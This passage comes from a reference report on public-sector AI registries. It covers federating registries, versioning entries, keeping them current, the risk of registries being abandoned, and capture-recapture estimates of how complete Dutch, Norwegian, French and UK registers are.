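Eastmere's chatbot might appear in the index twice, once from the council's registry and once from a county list. These two entries describe the same use, so the regulator wants to see them as one. The other councils' entries describe separate uses of the same product, and the regulator needs to see them all. A program that compares only the text could easily confuse the two cases, since every council may have pasted in the supplier's description.

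Das and Guha's work illustrates how hard the matching is. To find systems that appeared in both a national registry and an international collection, they compared titles, organisations, web addresses, dates and the meaning of the descriptions. This produced 490 possible pairs. They checked each by hand and confirmed 81. Merging all 490 automatically would have been wrong, or at least unjustified, about five times out of six. They may also have missed some true matches, because nobody has a complete list to check against.

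Checking by hand is practical at this scale. At an assumed five minutes a pair, the 490 pairs would take one person about 41 hours. A federation with hundreds of councils would produce many more pairs, but most of the easy ones would be resolved using identifiers, and staff would check only the doubtful ones.

Two matching entries may still disagree. Eastmere might list the chatbot as in use while the county still lists it as a pilot. If the index keeps only the newer answer, it may discard the right one, since the county's entry could be newer only because of an unrelated correction. Showing both answers with their sources is safer. Das and Guha gave every record a key combining its source, its original identifier and the kind of thing it describes, such as a system or a use. With the same information, the regulator could call Eastmere and settle the question.

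Poor search can also make it unclear where an entry came from. Users who searched the Dutch Algorithm Register for an organisation used to get other bodies' entries that merely mentioned its name. The register now suggests organisation names as users type. Without a similar feature, a search for Eastmere in a federated index might bring up every county tool that serves the town.

### When something was true and when someone entered it

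A history of changes lets an overseer see what an entry used to contain. The British *Algorithmic Transparency Standard in a standard format iteration 2* (2022) has a field for the dates on which a department updated its record, but this field doesn't show what changed.

Lorenz proposes what she calls bitemporal historisation, which keeps dated versions of all the data in the registry. "Bitemporal" means that the registry records two times for each fact, when it was true and when someone entered it. Suppose Eastmere's chatbot starts on model A in September 2025. In April 2026 the council learns that the supplier switched to model B on 1 March, and updates its entry. In June the supplier admits that the switch really took place on 15 February. The registry would then hold five rows:

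| Model | In use from | In use until | Entered | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 September 2025 | No end date | 3 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 |
| A | 1 September 2025 | 1 March 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| B | 1 March 2026 | No end date | 20 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| A | 1 September 2025 | 15 February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Current |
| B | 15 February 2026 | No end date | 9 June 2026 | Current |

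If model B leaked a claimant's documents on 20 February, the current rows show that Eastmere was using it that day. The older rows show that in May the registry listed model A for that date. An official who told the claimant in May that the council was not affected had relied on the best information in the registry. If Eastmere had overwritten the older rows, that official would look careless or dishonest.

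The two dates also show how long an entry was wrong. The first correction came 50 days after the switch date the council had at the time, and 64 days after the real one. A federated index needs a third date, recording when it copied each row. If the program visits only once a week, a regulator who searched on 21 April might still have seen the old answer.

Recording all this takes little storage, but somebody has to find out when each change happened. Officials will often enter the date they heard about a change instead, particularly if the contract doesn't require the supplier to report it. Peljto and colleagues could not establish whether either of the two German platforms they audited keeps a history of changes.

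### Clinical trials in more than one registry

Medicine has had a federation of this kind since 2007, when the World Health Organization (WHO) opened a search portal for clinical trials. Researchers register a trial with a national or regional registry, and more than 15 of these registries, along with ClinicalTrials.gov, supply their records to the WHO. The WHO sets the core data items, which now number 24 and include the sponsor, the treatment and the main outcome. Registries can also collect other data.

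Different laws and funders often require a trial that runs in several countries to appear in several registries. The WHO offers a Universal Trial Number, which the sponsor can obtain before registering anywhere and then give to every registry. The portal also groups records that contain one another's registration numbers. Both methods depend on researchers filling in the numbers, and a trial whose records aren't linked can look like two separate trials.

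The EU's older clinical trial register also contained duplicates, because it held a separate record for each country taking part in a trial. Software could group these records by their shared European trial number, but a researcher who counted every record would have overstated the number of trials.

Records matched across two registries can still disagree. *Prevalence of clinical trial status discrepancies* (Fleminger and Goldacre, 2018) compared 10,492 trials listed on both ClinicalTrials.gov and the EU register. The two registries disagreed about whether the trial had finished in 16.2 per cent of cases, or about 1,700 trials. In most of these, the American record listed the trial as completed while the European one still listed it as ongoing. That is a poor result for a field with only a few possible values, in a system with common rules and professional staff. Registries would probably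 disagree more often about fields such as an AI system's underlying model.

In the spring of 2020, demand for information about COVID-19 trials overwhelmed the portal, and the WHO temporarily closed it to outside users. Researchers could still search the national registries one by one, because those held the original records. The WHO also published its list of COVID-19 trials as a downloadable file. An AI index should offer its full contents as a download so that people can still use them when the site is unavailable.

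### Company registers in the European Union

The EU has linked its members' business registers since June 2017. Anyone can search for a company through the EU's e-Justice portal, while the national registers keep the official records. Each company has a European Unique Identifier, which combines a country code, a code for the national register and the company's number in that register. Countries did not have to renumber their companies, because the prefix makes each identifier unique. Councils could number their AI entries the same way.

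The registers also send each other notices. If a company becomes insolvent, its home register informs the registers in other countries where it has branches. A federation of AI registries could send similar notices about products. If a supplier marked the benefits chatbot as withdrawn, all 40 councils would get a notice, and their entries would carry a warning until somebody had checked them.

A related network, which links registers of companies' real owners, ran into a dispute over access. A 2018 EU law opened those registers to the public and required countries to connect them by March 2021. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public almost immediately. A 2024 law gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaign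 groups that work on money laundering.

The technical connection between the ownership registers did not protect public access to them. AI registries hold far less personal information, so a similar ruling is less likely, but police forces and suppliers could still object to sharing some fields. A federation should agree in advance who may read each field. Its index should also show when a local registry is withholding an answer, so that readers don't think the field was left blank.

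### What the centre still has to do

Germany's federal government cannot order the states to join a common registry for all their AI systems. Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues say that including the states would require either a change to the constitution or a treaty between the federal government and the states. A treaty could create a portal to separate federal and state registries. They call this "second best" at most, and recommend changing the constitution to allow a single registry.

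They object to the portal mainly because they presume it would be supervised less efficiently. A central authority with power over the states' registries would intrude on the states' independence, so each state would probably have to supervise its own. They want one independent authority to check entries, demand corrections and, if necessary, impose fines. This is a reasonable case for central checking, but moving every entry to a server in Berlin would not by itself give anyone the power to correct them.

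A portal can work with weaker powers than these, provided that a central team has the authority and staff to:

- set the core fields, define the permitted answers and announce changes before they take effect
- issue identifiers for organisations and products
- run the harvesting program and publish the date of each registry's last successful copy
- review possible duplicates and send disagreements back to the bodies that made the entries
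- keep old versions, including those from local registries that have closed.

These jobs need continuous funding, which is easy to overlook when a federated design appeals because local bodies do the work. The team also needs a way to respond when the staff of a registry don't answer its messages, such as labelling that registry's entries as unconfirmed so that the regulator knows to phone before relying on them.

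Small councils may not have the staff to run a registry that software can harvest. They should be able to type their entries directly into the central index, while larger ones keep their own registries and send copies of their entries. The regulator could still search all the entries at once, and Eastmere could close its registry later and stay in the index.

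## Keeping entries current and the registry alive

Eastmere's entry for its benefits chatbot can be right on the day an official files it and wrong a month later. If the supplier moves the chatbot to another language model without telling the council, the entry no longer matches the system. If the council corrects its entry but the harvesting program can no longer reach the council's registry, the national index no longer matches it. And if the official who looked after the registry leaves and nobody takes over, all its entries slowly become unreliable, though the website may look the same for years.

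In each case, the regulator searching for the leaking model would find the wrong model listed in the index, but different people have to fix the problem. Only the council and its supplier can notice that the chatbot has changed, while the central team has to fix a harvesting fault. An abandoned registry needs money or a new owner, and reminders won't help if nobody reads them.

### Entries that no longer match their systems

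An entry's edit history gives some clues to how current it is, without anyone having to inspect the system itself. Ben Swift's tracker of Australian agencies' AI transparency statements uses a Claude model to sort edits into cosmetic and substantive changes.

According to APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, the office, which oversees privacy and freedom of information, told the public until 23 October 2026 that it did not use AI for any of its functions. It then published a new statement saying it used AI in corporate work, public advice and case management. The office is unlikely to have started all of this in one week, so the old statement had probably been wrong for some time. The new statement has a placeholder, "XXXXX", for the date of its last update.

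Even a proper date may not show when a statement was published. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet changed the date on its statement from 28 February 2025 to 1 May 2026, but APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet* first recorded the new text on 3 September. Either the department published the text four months after dating it, or the tracker missed the change. Agencies also miss their own deadlines. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission promised an update by 15 June 2026, but it appeared on 28 September, 15 weeks late, according to APS AI Tracker's *Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission*.

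These three agencies made four substantive changes in total after tracking began in November 2025. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* lists another three, and its *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* lists two by the corporate regulator. That is nine changes by five agencies in ten to eleven months, or about two a year each. The five are not a random sample, and the government's new AI policy of December 2025 prompted some of the changes. Each statement also covers a whole agency, so a single system may change less often. Still, two changes a year is a reasonable figure to plan with.

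Contacts go out of date too, so a regulator who relies on a saved name may call the wrong person. The aged care commission replaced its accountable official in March 2026, and the corporate regulator moved the role to a different executive in September.

### How often to refresh an entry

A simple calculation, offered as an illustration, gives an idea of how often officials need to check. Suppose a system changes at random, on average λ times a year, and an official refreshes its entry every T years. Straight after a refresh the entry is right. After a time t, the chance that at least one change has made it wrong is 1 − e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Averaging that chance over the whole interval gives:

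average stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

| Changes to the system | Refreshed yearly | Refreshed quarterly | Refreshed monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years (λ = 0.5) | 21% | 6% | 2% |
| Two a year (λ = 2) | 57% | 21% | 8% |
| Six a year (λ = 6) | 83% | 48% | 21% |

American agencies update their inventories once a year. If their systems change twice a year on average, the share of entries that are wrong in some respect will rise from zero just after one update to 86 per cent just before the next, and will average more than half over the year.

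The formula treats each field alike, but a chatbot's legal basis may stay the same for years while its supplier changes the model every few months. Asking officials to confirm the whole form every month would waste their time. They could check the model and the contact quarterly and everything else once a year.

All 40 councils with the benefits chatbot buy it from one supplier, so when the supplier switches models, all 40 entries become wrong on the same day. This means 57 per cent should not be read as "about 23 of the 40 councils". The regulator may find every entry right or every entry wrong. The average is the same as if the entries went out of date separately, but the risk is much worse for someone who has to rely on the registry on one particular day. The supplier is the obvious one to report the change.

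### Copies that no longer match their source

Harvesting adds little delay when it works. If Eastmere's registry were always right and the chatbot changed twice a year, an index that copied the entry every night would be wrong about 0.3 per cent of the time, and one that copied it every week would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time. The danger is that the harvesting program could stop working without anyone noticing.

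Macgregor and Davidson (2026), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, give an idea of how often repository addresses stop working. They tested 3,751 European research repositories, mostly university collections of papers and data, listed in three directories, one of them an archived list from 2006. In June 2025 a program tried each repository's home page and the separate address that other software uses to harvest its records. They retested doubtful cases by hand. The home page had stopped working for 22 per cent of the repositories, and the harvesting address for 44 per cent.

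Government repositories had the widest gap between the shares of dead home pages and dead harvesting addresses, which programs use to collect records. Only 10 of the 59 had a dead home page, the lowest share of any type, but 34 had a dead harvesting address, the highest. Although the sample is small, the finding is directly relevant to a federated AI registry, which depends on government bodies keeping such addresses working.

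Some of the failures occurred because owners moved their repositories carelessly. In 148 cases, the owner redirected the old home page to the new site but left the harvesting address broken, so visitors could still reach the site but harvesting programs got an error. The 44 per cent may therefore overstate how many repositories have stopped sharing records, since some will have a working address that the directories never recorded.

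Open data portals that harvest from other portals store only descriptions of the data and point to the original site, as *Fostering the integration of European Open Data into Data Spaces* (2024) explains. If that site closes, the catalogue lists data that nobody can open. Missing files are common even on national portals. *An Integrated Usability Framework for Evaluating Open Government Data Portals* (2024) compared those of EU and Gulf countries and found that only Latvia, Luxembourg, Portugal, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had files for every dataset in the sample. An AI registry's entries are short enough for the index to copy in full, so they can remain available if the original site closes.

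Somebody outside the federation can also monitor its registries. Open Data Portal Watch, a project at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, aimed to save weekly snapshots of the portals it monitors, according to *Knowledge Graphs Evolution and Preservation* (2020). Anyone can download the data it collected for each portal and date, according to the project's *Quality Assessment and Monitoring of 280 Open Data Portals*. A similar archive for AI registries would let researchers see when entries stopped changing or disappeared.

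### Registries that nobody maintains

Open data portals and research databases are much older than AI registries, so they give a better idea of what happens after launch. *Towards Cleaning-up Open Data Portals* (2015) describes an attempt to fetch data from every listed portal running CKAN, a widely used open-source program. *NAR db status Version 2 and miRNAverse* (2025) follows biological databases over several decades.

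| Source | Sample | What counted as a failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macgregor and Davidson | 3,751 European research repositories, June 2025 | Home page no longer works | 22% |
| *Towards Cleaning-up Open Data Portals* | 139 CKAN portals, September 2015 | No adequate reply to a request for data | 35% |
| *NAR db status Version 2 and miRNAverse* | Biological databases first published 2002–2011 | No longer available | Almost half |

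The studies count different things, so their shares can't be compared directly. Some of the 49 CKAN portals that failed may still have worked in a browser. The research repositories include some that reopened at a new address without redirecting the old one. Macgregor and Davidson call these "zombies". But few of their cases can have been brief outages, because the domain name no longer existed for 751 of the 824 dead home pages.

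Older databases are much more likely to have disappeared. Almost half of the biological databases first published in the decade to 2011 are no longer available, compared with fewer than ten from each year from 2018 to 2023. The oldest public AI registries opened only in 2020, so those still online have not yet been through many changes of budget, staff or government.

Lack of money and staff is the usual explanation for closures. Macgregor and Davidson cite research in which repositories relied on funding lasting only two to five years and struggled to find qualified staff. In Code The City's *Statement from SODU2022*, Scottish open data practitioners similarly complain about projects that spend tens of thousands of pounds, then shut their publishing platforms and delete the data. They don't say how many projects have done this.

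Moving to a larger portal can also lose data. CU-CitizenAccess' *Urbana quietly closed its open data portal* (2025) reports that Urbana, Illinois, closed its nearly ten-year-old portal in summer 2025 without telling the public. The old site had more than 30 datasets. The city now uploads its data to the state's portal, but it did not move several public safety datasets there.

When a repository closes, works that cite it also become harder to check. Macgregor and Davidson found about 12,000 scholarly works that refer to material at dead repository addresses. An auditor's report that cites an AI registry entry would have the same problem if the registry disappeared.

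### How AI registries have fared

The Finnish company Saidot developed the first two city AI registers, in Amsterdam and Helsinki. At launch, Amsterdam's register listed three systems and Helsinki's listed five, according to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*. By June 2026, Amsterdam had 69 entries in the Dutch national register, though not all of them describe AI.

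Helsinki kept its own site, which had nine entries in September 2026, eight of them for chatbots. The City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* describes the register as constantly updated and covering all the AI systems the city uses. Nine systems would be very few for a city of nearly 700,000 people in 2026, and several entries describe chatbots that follow scripted rules.

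The first entry in the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* is for Urho, a chatbot about outdoor activities, and is listed under a heading for AI that the city currently uses. A note says the service has ended, but evidently nobody updated the description below it, which still presents the chatbot as in use on the city's sports pages.

Amsterdam's move to the national register put a ministry in charge of the site, which may be why the two registers turned out so differently. Amsterdam may also use more algorithms, or count more of them. The software can't explain the difference, because both registers shared it.

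Scotland's AI Register is still running, but sources disagree about whether public bodies must use it. The Scottish Government told a parliamentary committee in 2026 that use of the register "remains mandated for the public sector". GovInsider's *Governing AI in the legislative gap* describes it as currently voluntary and far from comprehensive, with compulsory registration starting in government departments and spreading in phases. Both accounts could be fair if ministers have told public bodies to register but don't enforce this.

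The Scottish Government's *Record your AI system* tells organisations to send a template to the AI policy team and keep the information up to date. It doesn't say how often to update it or mention retired systems. The policy team handles every submission, so it could easily send reminders if it has the staff.

Germany's Mission KI was a publicly funded project rather than a permanent office, and it closed in December 2025. Even a government-backed AI initiative can have an end date from the start.

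The Global Partnership on AI's 2024 map of 69 active repositories covers a single year, so it can't show how many have closed since. Someone could find out in a few days by visiting all 69 and noting the date of each one's newest entry. That date matters more than whether the page loads. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Scotland AI Register* (2025), for example, lists the Scottish register as active, but that status doesn't show whether its entries are current.

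Lists of registries also need upkeep. In a forum thread titled *Help make the most comprehensive list of open data portals*, a volunteer apologised for a large backlog of unchecked portals and blamed "too few volunteers spread thinly across many projects".

### When the centre removes entries

A well-funded registry can still lose entries if someone in charge orders them removed. In late January 2025, the US Office of Personnel Management told federal agencies to take down web pages that promoted what the new administration called gender ideology. Agencies removed thousands of pages within days. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also took datasets offline, including results from its long-running survey of teenagers' health.

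Data.gov, the government's central catalogue, lost roughly 2,000 listings in the same weeks. Data.gov mostly links to data on the agencies' own sites, and a listing can drop out when an address changes, so the loss doesn't prove that agencies deleted 2,000 datasets. Because deletions are hard to tell from broken links, a registry has good reason to publish a log of removals.

An earlier, smaller case was open.whitehouse.gov. The Obama administration had used the site to publish visitor logs and financial disclosures, and the incoming administration shut it down in March 2017, according to State of Open Data.

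Nobody can empty a federated registry by deleting one database, but its entries are safer only if some of the people running its servers are free to refuse an order to delete them. In 2025 the agencies already held their own pages, and one instruction still reached all of them because they answered to the same president. An elected city council might be free to refuse such an instruction, while a ministry's local office would not.

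Outside copies and legal duties gave better protection. Harvard Law School's library had been copying the data listed on Data.gov, and on 6 February 2025 it released an archive of more than 311,000 datasets. Doctors sued over the removal of health pages, and on 11 February a federal judge ordered the agencies to restore the ones they relied on. The judge based the order partly on a law that requires agencies to give adequate notice before withdrawing important information. Parliaments could write the same duty into the rules for an AI registry.

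### Keeping entries accurate

The most direct remedy is to require an update whenever the system changes. A contract can oblige the supplier to tell every customer about a new model, and the council then corrects its entry. The deadline has to be short. If a system changes twice a year and everyone takes the full 30 days to file, about 15 per cent of entries will be out of date at any time, more than with a monthly refresh. A seven-day limit reduces that to about 4 per cent.

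Contract renewal is a much weaker trigger on its own. With two changes a year and a renewal every three years, the formula gives a stale share of 83 per cent. Renewal is still a good time to add the clause about model changes, because the council has the most bargaining power before it signs.

Supplier notices will miss some changes, so a yearly review is still worth keeping. Suppose the notices catch eight in ten changes and officials record those straight away. If the remaining changes occur at a rate of 0.4 a year, a yearly review leaves about 18 per cent of entries stale. That is slightly better than relying on quarterly reviews alone, and it takes a quarter as many reviews.

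Expiry dates force the review to happen. When a live system's entry expires, the registry should label it "unconfirmed" and keep it. Deleting it would remove the regulator's only lead to a system that is probably still running, and reward an organisation that wanted it hidden. Some officials will click "confirm" without checking the entry. The form could make this harder by asking them to type in the current model instead of confirming the one on record.

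Automatic feeds suit facts that a computer already holds, such as the model named on a cloud bill or the date the system last ran. They work without reminders to staff and could report a change the same day. But a feed can't detect that a council has started using its chatbot to recommend decisions on claims. Like a harvested copy, each fact from a feed needs the date it last arrived.

Flagging overdue entries takes very little effort. The APS AI Tracker shows the date an agency gives for its last update next to the date of the last change the tracker detected. It also shows whether the yearly review is on time. An official registry could do the same and list overdue entries by organisation, so that journalists can ask about them. The registry as a whole needs a similar check. *From an Integrated Usability Framework to Lessons on Usability and Performance* (2024) notes that the French open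 data portal tracks its releases every month. A sudden stop in releases there would be easy to spot.

A registry should flag entries whose review is overdue, regardless of their age. *Open Data and the Status Quo* (2021) measured the freshness of German portals by counting the months since each dataset was published and last modified, but warned that age alone does not determine quality. An entry for a postal sorting machine might stay accurate for five years, and an official who confirms it unchanged has reviewed it properly.

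Retired systems should stay in the registry, because a claimant may appeal years after the decision. Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana also recommend this, according to Peljto and colleagues. Helsinki was right to keep Urho's entry, but should list it under a separate heading with the date the service ended.

### Giving the registry a keeper

None of these remedies works for long unless somebody has the job of running the registry. A law or binding policy should name the body responsible, give it a permanent budget line, and specify who takes over if the government abolishes it. A project grant can pay for building the site but is a poor way to fund running it afterwards.

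Lorenz's proposal splits the work into setting the rules, coordinating the participants and running the technology, and would allow the government to outsource the technology. Outsourcing is sensible for a small team, but it makes the registry dependent on its supplier. Scotland's register uses the same platform as the original Amsterdam and Helsinki ones, so one supplier's failure could have interrupted several registries that looked independent. The contract should give the keeper a full copy of the entries and their history in an open format, with enough notice to move them. Open-source software also helps, because another team could in principle take it over. *From an Integrated Usability Framework to Lessons on Usability and Performance* found public source code for 19 of 33 national data portals.

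Before moving or closing a registry, its keeper should count the entries in the old and new registries, explain each difference, and redirect both the public pages and the harvesting address. Urbana had just over 30 datasets, so this would have taken an afternoon there. A library or national archive should also hold regular copies, ideally under a different authority from the registry's.

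## Measuring how much is missing

The Dutch Algorithm Register grew from 675 entries in January 2025 to about 1,000 that September, according to the interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Its completeness also depends on how many algorithms should have been in it. If Dutch public bodies had 1,500 to register throughout that period, completeness rose from 45 to 67 per cent. It fell to 33 per cent if they adopted enough new ones to double that total to 3,000.

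An auditor can estimate how many systems are missing from a registry by looking inside the organisations, requesting documents under freedom of information law, comparing the registry with contracts or privacy records, or comparing two lists that different people compiled independently.

### The Dutch audit of 2024

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which examines central government spending, surveyed 70 government organisations whose work affects citizens and businesses. It asked them to list every AI system they were using, were testing or had tested in the past five years, and all 70 replied. *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024) reports that they listed 433 systems, of which 22, or 5 per cent, were in the Algorithm Register.

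Many of the 433 systems did not have to be registered, so that 5 per cent doesn't measure how complete the register is. Only 120 were in use, while 167 were experiments still running, 141 had ended, and the status of five was unknown. When an MP asked why the share was so low, the state secretary replied in January 2025 that some systems need no entry, such as experiments that don't affect citizens or businesses, or systems whose effects are mainly indirect (Ergin and Szabó, *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2025).

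The register's estimated coverage depends heavily on which systems it is measured against. If all 22 registered systems were in use, the register covered 18 per cent of the 120 systems in use. About two-thirds of the 433 systems mainly served internal processes. If the same was true of the 120 in use, only about 40 of them affected the public directly, and the register could have covered as much as 55 per cent of those.

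The count of 433 is uncertain because the auditors followed up with organisations that left fields blank, but did not check whether the lists were complete or correct. One organisation worried that AI might arrive inside a supplier's software without anyone noticing, so the true number was probably higher. Organisations also disagreed about risk. Three put their systems for comparing fingerprints in three different risk classes, though they may have been using them for different jobs.

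All Dutch ministries promised to register at least their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. In August of that year the cabinet acknowledged that progress was still insufficient, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Room letter with cabinet response to report AI and Algorithm Risks Netherlands* (2025). In September the interior ministry said it had asked the government's audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, still rated progress insufficient in February 2026. According to its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the register contains only a selection of algorithms because registration is barely compulsory.

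Some public bodies have started to give parliament their own totals. The social affairs ministry (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid) reported that the Inlichtingenbureau, an agency that exchanges data for checking benefits, had 16 algorithms in the register's second-highest category and would publish another five during the year. Presumably the other 11 were already public, which would make completeness 69 per cent. The agency's total had been 25 a year earlier and fell partly because a service had ended, so an agency's completeness can rise without any new entries.

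### Requests to the ten largest cities

Freedom of information requests let outsiders look for missing systems without an auditor's powers. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, tried this in a study dated 26 November 2025, *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025). Bagchi first counted the ten largest municipalities' entries in the register. She then asked each city for its impact assessments and bias analyses of algorithms used since January 2022 to detect fraud or score people's risk in welfare and law enforcement.

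| City | Entries in the register | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | Documents, three to four months late |
| Utrecht | 41 | Documents, three to four months late |
| The Hague | 37 | No documents after more than six months |
| Rotterdam | 18 | Some documents after seven months, too late for the study |
| Groningen | 15 | Documents, a few weeks late |
| Tilburg | 13 | No impact assessments to release |
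| Eindhoven | 2 | Reported using no such algorithms |
| Almere | 1 | Reported using no such algorithms |
| Breda | 0 | No documents after more than six months |
| Nijmegen | 0 | Documents on time |

The ten cities had 193 entries, of which 149 described algorithms in use. The released documents covered 11 algorithms in four cities, including Nijmegen, which had nothing in the register. None of Tilburg's 13 entries was for profiling or fraud detection. Bagchi reports that the city used several algorithms of the kind she had asked about, but it had never written an impact assessment for them. Breda had no entries either, although journalists at Follow the Money had found in 2024 that the city used dragnet methods to look for fraud in poor neighbourhoods.

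These findings prove that entries are missing, but not what share. Dutch law requires cities to release only documents that already exist, so nobody can use it to make a city compile a list of its algorithms. A city that never assessed an algorithm has no document to release, so the method tends to miss the worst-managed systems.

Requesting the information from municipalities is also slow. According to Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities*, only Nijmegen met the legal deadline. Utrecht explained in its decision letter that the search took longer than expected (Gemeente Utrecht, 2025). Eindhoven first objected that the request was too large and that only one employee knew the algorithms concerned, then reported a month later that it had no such algorithms.

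Two details in the study suggest better measures. Rotterdam's audit office had identified at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms, but the city's register had only 18 entries, so at most 30 per cent of that group was registered. Nearly all the cities use software for parking enforcement and for checking faces against passports, but only some register it. An auditor could count the entries for parking enforcement in an afternoon and divide by the number of municipalities. This would measure completeness for only one kind of system, but it wouldn't require anyone's cooperation.

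### Contracts and privacy records

Organisations keep other records that mention AI systems, such as contracts, invoices and the assessments that data protection law requires for risky uses of personal data. An auditor can list the systems in these records, check the registry for each one and ask the organisation about any that are absent. A list of named systems to follow up is more useful to the registry's staff than a percentage of systems missing.

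In the Court of Audit's figures, organisations were using or still testing 287 systems. They had bought 83 from suppliers, developed 57 with others and built 115 entirely by themselves. The origin of the other 32 was unknown or did not fit these groups. A search of contracts could therefore find about half of the systems at best, and fewer if a contract for case-management software didn't mention that the software includes AI.

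Privacy records would be little better. For 54 per cent of the 433 systems, the organisations could not show that they had assessed the risks. Where they had, it was mostly in a privacy assessment. Municipalities must also keep a general record of how they process personal data, but an earlier Bits of Freedom study (2022) found that these records were often incomplete and out of date.

Checking a registry against both purchase contracts and privacy assessments should reveal more missing systems than using either alone, since a system built in-house has no purchase contract but may well have a privacy assessment. The combined list still gives only a minimum count of deployed systems. Systems that appear in neither record are probably less likely to be in the registry too, so this check will tend to make the registry look more complete than it is.

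### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. They then make a second catch and count how many of those fish carry a mark. The same arithmetic works for AI systems. Suppose a registry has n₁ entries, a second list has n₂, and m systems are on both. If the people who compiled the second list were equally likely to find registered and unregistered systems, the registered share of their list should be close to the registered share of all systems:

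m ÷ n₂ ≈ n₁ ÷ total, so total ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

This version tends to overshoot when there are few matches, and it fails completely when there are none. Statisticians therefore usually prefer a corrected one:

total ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Suppose a registry has 60 entries, a journalist's list has 40 systems, and 24 are on both. The registry contains 60 per cent of the journalist's list, so it is probably about 60 per cent complete. The corrected formula gives an estimated total of 99 systems. Together the two lists contain 76 different systems, so about 23 are on neither.

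Das and Guha provide the counts needed to try this on real registries. They compared several national registries with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection of government technology projects, and counted the systems that appeared in both. They did not estimate totals; the last three columns below are this reference's calculations from their counts.

| Country | National registry | European collection | On both | Estimated total | Range from chance alone | Estimated completeness of national registry |
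|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 241 | 212–271 | 74% |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 544 | 344–743 | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 2,600 | 900–4,300 | 5% |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 25,500 | 10,900–40,000 | 6% |

The ranges are rough 95 per cent intervals that allow only for chance in which systems each list included. They are widest where matches are few, because each match then has a large effect. In Mexico, Das and Guha compared 119 national entries with four from another international collection and found no matches. The formula still gives a total of 599, but a single match would have halved it.

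### Why the Dutch estimate is wrong

If the total were 25,500, the Netherlands would have registered about one algorithm in 17, even though its register is one of the largest in the world. The register certainly has gaps, but the estimate depends on assumptions that these two lists don't meet.

The estimate is too high because the lists cover different things. The Dutch register accepts algorithms of every kind, while Das and Guha used only those records in the European collection that gave AI as the main technology. A fixed rule for calculating a local tax could therefore be in the Dutch register but never in their sample. The estimate would be too high even if both lists were perfect. Suppose one list has all 1,000 of a country's government algorithms and the other has all 200 of its AI projects. If 100 of those projects are too experimental for the first list, there are 1,100 systems in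 total, but the formula gives about 2,000.

Counting only the AI systems in the Dutch register greatly reduces the estimated total. The research institute TNO (2025) found that at least 105 of the 670 algorithms then in the register, or about 16 per cent, were AI. If the same share applied to the 1,507 entries that Das and Guha collected, about 236 were AI, and the estimated total falls from 25,500 to about 4,000. The lower figure is also unreliable, because it still depends on nine matches and on a share that may have changed.

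Missed matches also raise the estimate. Das and Guha accepted only clear matches, which suited their purpose but can miss real ones. If they overlooked nine Dutch matches, the estimate should be about 13,400. False matches would lower the estimate.

Differences in the systems' ages may also have hidden or prevented matches. Six of the nine shared Dutch entries were marked as past development and no longer in operation, compared with 3.8 per cent of the register's other entries. The European collection may therefore have picked up mainly older Dutch projects. A system that closed before the register opened, or started after the European researchers last looked, had little chance of being on both lists, which again makes the estimate too high.

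Well-known systems bias the estimate the other way. A prize-winning chatbot is likely to be on both lists, while an obscure scoring tool in a small town may be on neither. The lists then share more systems than they would by chance, so the formula gives too low a total. The French and Norwegian figures fit this pattern. Shared entries in the French registry had on average 87.1 per cent of their fields filled in, against 82.3 per cent for the others, and in Norway the figures were 70.8 and 62.3 per cent. Organisations that document their systems well may get them onto more lists, though full entries are also easier to match than sparse ones. In the Netherlands, shared entries were less complete than the others.

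The Dutch estimate is almost certainly too high, because the upward biases outweigh the downward ones. Only 5.4 per cent of the European collection's Dutch records had a match in the national register, and Das and Guha note that such a low overlap may reflect differences in definitions or reach. The Norwegian estimate is more believable because the lists overlap much more, but it could easily be too low. If the European researchers took some of their records from Norway's own inventory, those records were bound to match and provide no evidence about the systems Norway left out.

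### How cancer registries use the method

Cancer registries have the same problem, because nobody has a complete list of people with cancer. They collect information from hospitals, pathology laboratories and death certificates. They can compare these sources to estimate how many patients are missing from all of them.

The sources are rarely independent. A patient whose tumour went to a laboratory has usually been to a hospital as well, so those two sources share more patients than they would by chance, and a two-list estimate underestimates the number of missing cases. Statisticians reduce the problem by adding a third source, which lets them fit models that allow for some pairs of sources to overlap more than others. They also make separate estimates by age, region and type of cancer, since doctors investigate some patients less thoroughly. No model can correct for patients who had no chance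 of appearing in any source.

Registries therefore check the result in ways that don't depend on overlap. They count the patients they first heard about from a death certificate. If there are many, the registry is probably also missing people who survived. They compare deaths with new cases, because an unusually high ratio may mean that new cases have gone unreported. They also sometimes send staff to search a sample of hospital files from scratch.

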